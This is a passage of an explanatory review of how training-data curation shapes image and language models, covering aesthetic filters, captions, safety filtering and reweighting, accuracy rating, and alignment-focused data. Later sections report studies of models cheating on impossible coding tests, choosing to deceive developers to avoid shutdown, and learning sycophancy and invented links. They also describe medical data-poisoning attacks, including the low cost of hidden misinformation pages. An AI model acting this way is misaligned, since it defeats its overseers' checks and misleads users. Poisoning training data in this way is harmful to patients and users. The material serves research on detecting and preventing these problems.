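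Image generators usually exaggerate this effect because they strengthen the prompt's influence, as Fan and colleagues did with labels for text. Park and colleagues recommend a strength of 5 to 7.5. In the idealised formula, a strength of 5 multiplies the odds of dramatic lighting by $(0.16/0.06)^5$, about 135, which raises its share to 97%. Real generators only approximate the formula, but it helps explain how a mild preference among voters can become a generator's usual style.

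### Pony Diffusion's score_9

The developer of Pony Diffusion, a popular generator of cartoon characters, also used site votes at first. *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, the developer's own account, gives several reasons for abandoning them. Users voted for content as well as quality, so explicit pictures and favourite characters scored higher. Older pictures had different scores from newer ones, and a score of 100 could be exceptional on one site and average on another.

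The developer instead spent weeks rating about 20,000 pictures from 1 to 5, then trained a classifier on the ratings and CLIP's summaries of the pictures, and used it to score the rest. The scores therefore reflected one person's biases instead of the crowd's. The official page for PurpleSmartAi's *Pony Diffusion V6* describes its 2.6 million training images as ranked by the author's personal preferences.

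In earlier versions, the best pictures had the tag "score_9" and the next best "score_8". For V6, the developer wanted users to be able to ask for everything above a given level, so the best pictures got six tags in a row, "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up, score_6_up ...". The next best got "score_8" followed by the last four.

The tags always appeared together, so the model learned to associate good pictures with the whole string rather than with each tag. The developer noticed only after training was more than half done, and switching to shorter tags then had little effect. As a result, "score_9" alone worked much less well, and users had to paste all six tags into every prompt.

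The tags were also of little use for avoiding bad pictures through negative prompts, which list what an image generator should steer away from. The developer left pictures scoring below 4 out of V6's training data to save computing time, so the model never learned what a "score_1" picture looks like.

The quality tags also carry some bias, and the developer suggests trying prompts without them when using an add-on that imitates a particular style. A later account, *Long path to V7 and beyond*, attributes much of the odd contrast and plastic-like shading in early AI images to what CLIP rates as good-looking. That explanation is an experienced developer's judgement rather than the result of a controlled test.

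Replacing CLIP in the classifier didn't solve the problem. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* describes trials with other vision models. After the developer gave similar ratings to a few very different pictures with similar poses, some of these models scored the pose far too highly. Adding more ratings fixed one such error, but then another appeared. The developer went back to the original CLIP model and added 10,000 ratings, mainly of realistic images.

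Artist names can also work as quality tags. AstraliteHeart explains in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* that a well-known artist's name improves pictures but also pulls them towards that artist's usual subjects. Pony's captions leave these names out so that the model can't copy individual styles. V7 has tags for groups of similar artists instead.

Quality tags became less important in V7, and this was partly unintended. According to the model card, *pony-v7-base*, "score_9" no longer improves the picture for some prompts. V7 uses a different text encoder, the part of the generator that interprets the prompt, and other words in the prompt often outweigh the tags. For example, "portrait" may produce a photographic style however strongly the user asks for something else. The developer has tested several explanations without finding a clear cause.

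### Faulty anatomy and illegible text

There is little direct evidence that selecting for appeal makes pictures less correct, though it plausibly could. Park and colleagues warn that tuning a model to human preferences makes its pictures less varied and a poorer match for the real range of pictures, and makes later training harder. They therefore released their models without such tuning, but they report no measurements of the harm.

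Lettering is a clearer example of harm from data selection. V7 renders text less well than AuraFlow, the general-purpose model it is based on. V7's developer thinks this is mainly because the training data concentrated on pictures without text, so the model lost the ability. The developer says that images with text make up half of the training data for Seedream, a generator known for good lettering. But V7's loss may have little to do with aesthetic scores, because a collection of character art would contain little text no matter how it was ranked.

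Illustrious also renders text poorly, although its developers removed few images. It can sometimes produce "Merry Christmas" or "Happy New Year", which appear often in its training data, but it usually fails on full sentences. The cause seems to be too few examples and an old design rather than strict filtering.

The effect of an aesthetic filter on anatomy is uncertain. People tend to dislike badly drawn hands, so filtering drawings might remove some of the errors. Filtering photographs can remove few, because nearly every hand in them already has five fingers. Park and colleagues attribute their improvements in anatomy to training on larger images.

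A direct test would compare two generators trained on the same number of images with the same captions, one set chosen by aesthetic score and the other at random. Researchers could then count fingers, read signs and check each picture against its prompt. None of the accounts of LAION's predictor, Illustrious or Pony includes such a comparison.

### Rewards from an online community

Reward training comes closer to a test, because researchers can compare the same generator before and after it. *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) used reactions from Picsart, a platform where people share and edit pictures. It measured the popularity of AI-generated pictures by how many times other users edited, or "remixed", them. The dataset has 1.7 million images and feedback from 1.5 million users.

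The researchers paired popular pictures with ignored ones made from the same prompts. Popular pictures were in the top 1% by number of remixes or had been chosen by one of 174 influential users. Ignored pictures had no remixes, despite having at least as many views as 99% of remixed pictures had before their first remix. All the pictures appeared under a single Picsart account, so the creators' followers couldn't affect the counts. This method controls for visibility far better than counting raw likes does.

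The reward model picked the popular picture in 69.7% of new pairs. Two simpler scores were less accurate. LAION's aesthetic predictor picked the popular picture 55.3% of the time, and a CLIP score for how well a picture matches its prompt did so 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. How well a picture matched its prompt apparently had almost no effect on whether people wanted to edit it.

Other groups of raters had different priorities. The same matching score agreed with people's choices 62.5% of the time on HPD v2, where paid annotators had to consider both image quality and the prompt, and 60.8% of the time on Pick-a-Pic, where users chose between pictures made from their own prompts. As with forum votes, people's choices depend on the question they are answering, and a Picsart user looking for a background has no reason to consider the prompt someone else wrote.

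Isajanyan and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with their reward. They scored a million pictures that Picsart users had generated and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring picture for each prompt. This resembles one round of a curation loop, except that they kept the lowest-scoring pictures and gave them a special tag, which they later used as a negative prompt. The table shows the results for general prompts from outside Picsart.

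| Score | Before | After | Share of comparisons won by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Reward | −0.095 | −0.062 | 75.6% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.902 | 6.011 | 71.2% |
| ImageReward | 0.117 | 0.288 | 70.6% |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 0.280 | 0.278 | 43.8% |

Only one of the six scores fell, the match with the prompt. On prompts from Picsart, it fell a little more, from 0.260 to 0.256. Isajanyan and colleagues suggest that users may accept a poorer match for a picture that is better for editing.

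The fall in prompt matching is small, and the evidence for it is mixed. Scores rose on ImageReward, another reward model, which was trained on annotators' judgements of both quality and fit with the prompt. No human evaluation checked whether the new pictures contained what the prompts described. Half of the fine-tuning data came from a set of 625,000 LAION images, apparently the one that Schuhmann had selected with a threshold of 6.5. Those images and their web captions may therefore explain some of the rise in the aesthetic score, and perhaps some of the fall in matching.

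### Captions that describe the picture

Developers have had more success getting generators to follow prompts by improving captions than by choosing more attractive pictures. LAION took its captions from the alternative text on web pages, which website owners write for their own purposes. A photograph of a brown dog on a red sofa might have the caption "Summer sale". A model trained on that pair learns nothing from it about how to draw a brown dog on request, however attractive the photograph is. For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI had another model write detailed new descriptions of the training images, and the generator became much better at following long prompts. Many developers have since adopted this method, known as recaptioning.

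Tags also rarely record where things are in a picture or who is doing what, even when they list everything in it. The first version of Illustrious could draw stained glass or a sword, but had trouble with "covering wound with left hand". For version 2.0, Park and colleagues gave each image both tags and sentences. They report that the model handles ordinary language better and writes text somewhat better, but it also had far more training images, so the added sentences may not explain all of the improvement.

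Pony's developer had detailed captions for only half of V6's images and considered that a breakthrough. For V7, every image had one. The captioning model received each picture's tags to help it identify characters. It had to describe each object's colour, size, shape and position, and put the style in a separate passage. Unlike a quality tag, such a caption is something anyone can check against the picture without sharing the author's taste.

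Machine-written captions bring errors of their own. One captioning model that Pony's developer tested tended to add plausible details that weren't in the picture. If captions often mention an umbrella that isn't there, the generator learns that it can leave the umbrella out when someone asks for one. Nearly all of V7's captions were also long. The developer believes this is why a small prompt change sometimes makes the picture much worse, and has started to write several captions of different lengths for each image.

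### Removing sexual and violent images

A filter that has nothing to do with beauty can also change who appears in a model's pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of training examples. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind, then repeatedly asked people to label images that were hard to classify. OpenAI chose to lose harmless images rather than miss harmful ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break the company's rules.

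To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations.

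The overall change in the captions seems too small to explain the CEO pictures by itself. The ratio of mentions of women to mentions of men fell by about 9%. If the first model had drawn men 70% of the time, a shift of that size would raise the figure to only about 72%. The filters may have removed particular kinds of pictures of women, or the generator may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by weighting the remaining images. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and gave each remaining image the weight

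$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{full}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

Suppose a dataset is half dog pictures and half cat pictures, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. The filtered data is one-third dogs and two-thirds cats. To restore the even balance, each dog picture gets a weight of $\frac{1/2}{1/3}=1.5$ and each cat picture gets $\frac{1/2}{2/3}=0.75$, so a dog picture counts twice as much as a cat picture.

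The classifier must not be too accurate, because a perfect one would identify exactly which images the filter had removed and give all the remaining ones the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, so that it would detect broad categories such as dogs or women but not the filter's exact rule.

With the weights, the reduction for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% reduction for "man" became a 1% increase. (One sentence in OpenAI's account lists the two words in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model's pictures for the prompts that had shown the bias were also much closer to the unfiltered model's. Weighting undoes only the imbalance that the filter added, and the unfiltered model already drew more male than female CEOs. Weighting also can't restore variety.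 If a filter removes nearly all pictures of women swimming, the few that remain will count for more, but the model will still have only those few to learn from.

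## Curation aimed at accuracy and safe behaviour

OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent pictures directly targeted the content the company wanted to remove. Most quality signals for text are less direct, because they measure appeal or usefulness for benchmarks rather than accuracy. Developers can also ask a rater whether a page is accurate, compare claims with an outside source, remove knowledge they don't want a model to have, or add examples of how it should behave.

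### Asking a rater about accuracy

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models trained on web pages that had been rated for quality. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 rated 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality. Its instructions listed six criteria: factual reliability and credible sources, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth, and general usefulness. A much smaller classifier learned to predict these ratings and scored the rest of the web text, reading only the first 512 tokens of each page.

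The classifier had an F1 score of 75.1%, a measure that reflects both missed items and false alarms. It gave the same rating as Llama to 81% of 10,000 test pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Of the 2,630 pages it rated high, Llama had rated 1,930 high, 623 medium and 77 low.

These figures measure agreement with Llama, which could not look up the facts. Llama also combined all six criteria into one rating, so a clear, detailed and grammatical page can rate high despite a false claim. The classifier cannot detect an error in the second half of a long article.

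In a small trial, the top 10% of pages by this score were about as useful for benchmarks as FineWeb-Edu. The finished models, however, did worse than their competitors. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68 on six English benchmarks, compared with 78 for the slightly smaller OLMo 2 and 77 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Natural Questions, where a model has to supply a fact instead of choosing one from a list, it answered about 19% correctly, compared with 26% for OLMo 2.

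To compare the models' writing, Godey and colleagues cut off stories, news reports, book summaries and scientific abstracts partway through, asked several models to continue them, and had a Llama model judge the results. The judge rated the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model clearly higher than the others on both French collections, and also above OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on the abstracts. It scored grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, so an invented finding in good scientific prose could score very well. It may also favour some of the same qualities as the other Llama model, which rated the training pages.

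The low benchmark scores may have other causes, including untested choices in the training code and several changes to the data mixture, though the researchers doubt that these mattered much. Leaked test questions may also have raised the competing models' scores. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make any leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon classifier did not rank the questions disproportionately high. However, Li and colleagues had removed MMLU passages from their own filtered data without lowering the model's score, so leaks are unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

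The experiment doesn't show whether rating pages for accuracy made the models more accurate. A fair test would train one model on pages rated for all six criteria and another on pages rated for all of them except accuracy, then ask both models about common misconceptions.

### Medical errors and a knowledge graph

A disclaimer often fails to stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood. Even Mohri and colleagues, who argue that large models can do without filters, expect well-written false statements to do harm. Alber and colleagues measured that harm in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025).

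According to TechSpot, researchers chose 60 medical topics that appear in about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, replaced some of the genuine text with it, and trained new models on the altered data. When misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one medical field, the models made more errors on the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

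The researchers then reduced the false text to 0.001% of all the training data, or one token in 100,000. More than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, though some of those errors would have occurred anyway. Carew, in a summary for doctors, puts the increase in inaccurate answers at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038. The effect at this lowest proportion is small and only just statistically significant, and it comes from a single training dataset.

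False text that makes up 0.001% of the training data could be more than 1% of what a model reads about a single topic, because each of the 60 topics takes up only about 0.075% of the documents on average. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to reach that share for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and that generating them would cost less than $100. The attacker would also have to get the articles into a web crawl. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says one way is to hide them in a web page's code, where human visitors can't see them.

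The altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks. This isn't surprising, since a model can be wrong about one vaccine and still do well on a broad exam. Careful prompts and further training on instructions didn't fix the altered models, so the team checked their answers instead.

One method checks medical answers against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up how the graph connects them, and flags claims that the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, the method caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

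That figure is the check's sensitivity, which doesn't account for false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 64 of them. If it also flagged a tenth of the 930 sound answers, it would raise 93 false alarms, more than the number of harmful answers it caught. True statements about a new drug are especially likely to be flagged, because the graph may not yet include the drug.

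### Claims that a computer can check

Checks against something outside the text work best for code and mathematics. A developer can run a program on test cases, compare a numerical answer with the known one, or have a proof checker verify each step of a formal proof. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks, and a developer can repeat the check millions of times.

Even so, a check catches only the faults it tests for. Wen and colleagues' models learned to pass two easy tests without writing more correct programs, and code that trusts every security certificate will pass any test that checks only whether the app connects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes coding tasks made deliberately impossible, for example by requiring a running time that no program could achieve. A model can pass the tests only by cheating, and many models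 do.

Contested claims are harder to check because the answer often depends on conditions that a short statement leaves out. "Aspirin prevents heart attacks" is a good basis for treating many people who have already had one, but for healthy older people the risk of bleeding generally outweighs the benefit. Checking against a knowledge graph that only links aspirin to the prevention of heart attacks would let through bad advice for the second group. On a disputed economic policy, there may be no reference that both sides accept. Reference works also go out of date, and the medical literature still contains treatments that better evidence has replaced.

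A developer can still check some details on a contested page, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether a cited trial found what the page reports. If the main claim is still unresolved, leaving it unscored makes more sense than counting it as true or false.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

To filter out dangerous knowledge, a developer needs to judge documents by topic rather than accuracy, because the accurate ones are the most important to remove.

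In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They listed technical terms from about 24,000 relevant papers and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

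The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but less sensitive facts. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of the two revised versions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. They showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

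The filter's effects also withstood tampering, which matters because anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of training meant to undo them. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, the main rival method, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

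A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. Nothing they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model with web search can find such passages itself, but the researchers note that a person with the same search tool can too.

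Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a small classifier scored as harmful and trained a new model from scratch. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the original model's advantage over chance. The absolute drop is small because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Tests of prose, code, natural science and general knowledge showed no significant loss, while the results for mathematics were noisier.

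On artificial test documents, the best detector was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions. But when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a classifier of this kind as a second step after the small classifier, the filtered model had slightly more dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. They did not test how much of the knowledge an attacker could restore by retraining the model or by putting documents in the prompt, and left this for later work.

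O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond removal by adding false versions of the biology papers to the final stage of training. This failed to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better. In the medical experiment, false articles left the benchmark scores unchanged. Together, these results are a strong reason not to use multiple-choice exams to detect misinformation in training data.

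Few outsiders know how widely companies filter in this way. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI disclosed that it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the big laboratories could easily do such filtering but reveal very little about it.

### Text about how AI systems behave

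*Alignment Pretraining* found that adding good examples changes a model's behaviour more effectively than removing bad ones. Its models were the same size as O'Brien's, and the added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

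| Pretraining text | Questions with matching added documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples carried over to questions that none of the added documents covered, but the harm from the bad examples did not. The benefit also persisted through later training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model with good examples averaged 4 percentage points lower on seven ability benchmarks. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well and lowered the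 benchmark average by 2 points.

A model that chooses the better of two written options may still not act well. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason. The good examples still improved results on the original questions, but by less. In realistic conversations, models trained on good examples mostly scored about the same as models trained on bad ones, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average. Possibly, any text about AI misconduct makes the subject more prominent in the model, which helps it learn good behaviour in later training.

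Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples can cancel the effect. Their models, which had up to 110 billion parameters, chose ships for trading voyages, either to maximise profit or to follow a fictional charter. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

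This is probably because the ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so training on them did not push the model towards either, whereas only the profit motive could explain the other 164. The model trained on those examples could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on examples that required only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on text about the charter. The gain shrank when they removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

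Pretraining text may also affect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct makes it behave badly in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Training on documents that distinguished this kind of cheating from generally bad character stopped the wider misbehaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), earlier exposure to misaligned responses increased the spread of misbehaviour from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but made little difference on the easiest. *Alignment Pretraining*'s documents about well-behaved AI did not protect against emergent misalignment, so the content of the added text evidently matters.

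### Predicting what a dataset will teach

All these experiments measured a dataset's effects after training. It takes less compute to run the data through an existing model before training and examine the model's internal activity. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a method that uses persona vectors, which are directions in this activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. If the answers in a dataset lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own answers would, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI has found similar internal features that separate misaligned models from aligned ones, and proposes using them as an early warning.

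Persona vectors require a developer to name the trait in advance, whereas Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) looks for unexpected traits. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It recorded which concepts became active in a model as the model processed the pairs, and used them to predict which behaviours direct preference optimisation would strengthen or weaken. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model then learned ($R^2=0.9$).

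The data also taught the model some clearly unintended behaviours. The preferred answers often complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, so training weakened the model's safeguards. The data also rewarded links to outside resources, so the model learned to look helpful to raters by adding many more links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them to invented addresses. Another group of pairs taught it to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics. Its general sycophancy barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

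Goodfire restored the safeguards while keeping most of the gain in general ability, but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. To test the method on a known fault, it added mentions of goblins to some of the answers. The model trained on them mentioned goblins in about half its responses. Goodfire then used the method to find the responsible data and remove the effect.

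Goodfire sells a product based on this work, so independent tests would be valuable. Ai2, the lab that created the dataset, confirms that Goodfire predicted changes before a full training run and traced a loss of safety to individual examples. In a separate project, Goodfire tested this kind of tracing more directly. It removed the 30,000 most suspect pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and trained again.

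A dataset can also fail because it is missing examples the model needs. In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues break a developer's goal into smaller abilities and check before training whether the examples cover each one.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Even a filter that judged the content of every document perfectly could miss some of what a model learns from them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any numbers with suspicious associations and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy acquired the trait too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

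Broadly, a model's outputs carry faint statistical traces of its parameters. If a second model starts from the same parameters, training it to imitate those outputs makes it more like the first model in every respect, including traits unrelated to the subject of the outputs. A filter that checks the text's meaning can't detect these traces. Developers who use one model to write training data for related models should therefore record which model wrote what, and test how that model behaves as well as checking its text.

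*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a related case in which the original GPT-4.1 became misaligned after being trained on a misaligned version's descriptions of itself. The misalignment appeared mostly when the model acted as an agent. Training the original on its own self-descriptions had no similar effect. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the two sets of descriptions also differed visibly.

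Facts that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. An episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast hosted by Qureshi in mid-2026 describes a model trained on details, such as a favourite soup and composer, that all fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as him, although each detail on its own would have passed a thorough safety audit.

### What each method catches, misses and costs

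Scoring documents takes little computing power compared with training. Godey and colleagues needed about 2,800 processor-hours to rate 6.5 billion English pages, while training their 8-billion-parameter model took 164,000 hours on faster processors. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. Correcting a filter that removed the wrong text takes more computation than scoring, because the developer has to pretrain the model again. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours.

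| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings | Errors that the rating model recognises | Plausible falsehoods, and errors late in long pages | Rating a sample with a large model, then scoring every page |
| Knowledge graph | Claims that the recorded facts don't support | Conditional, disputed or very new claims | Keeping the graph complete and current |
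| Tests for code and mathematics | Wrong results | Faults that no test covers, such as security holes | Writing thorough tests |
| Removal by subject | Documents on a topic that the developer can define | Information supplied in a prompt | Harmless documents on the same topic |
| Added examples of good conduct | Poor default behaviour | Behaviour that later training teaches | A few points on benchmarks |
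| Prediction from internal activity | Unintended lessons in preference data | False claims with no distinctive internal sign | Analysing a model's concepts in advance |

A fluent page with a wrong drug dose could get past most of these methods, because it would rate well, isn't on a forbidden subject, and teaches no bad trait. Only checking the page against outside knowledge is likely to catch the error, and that is the most expensive check to run on a whole corpus. A developer with a limited budget could reserve it for subjects such as medicine, where errors do the most harm and good references exist.
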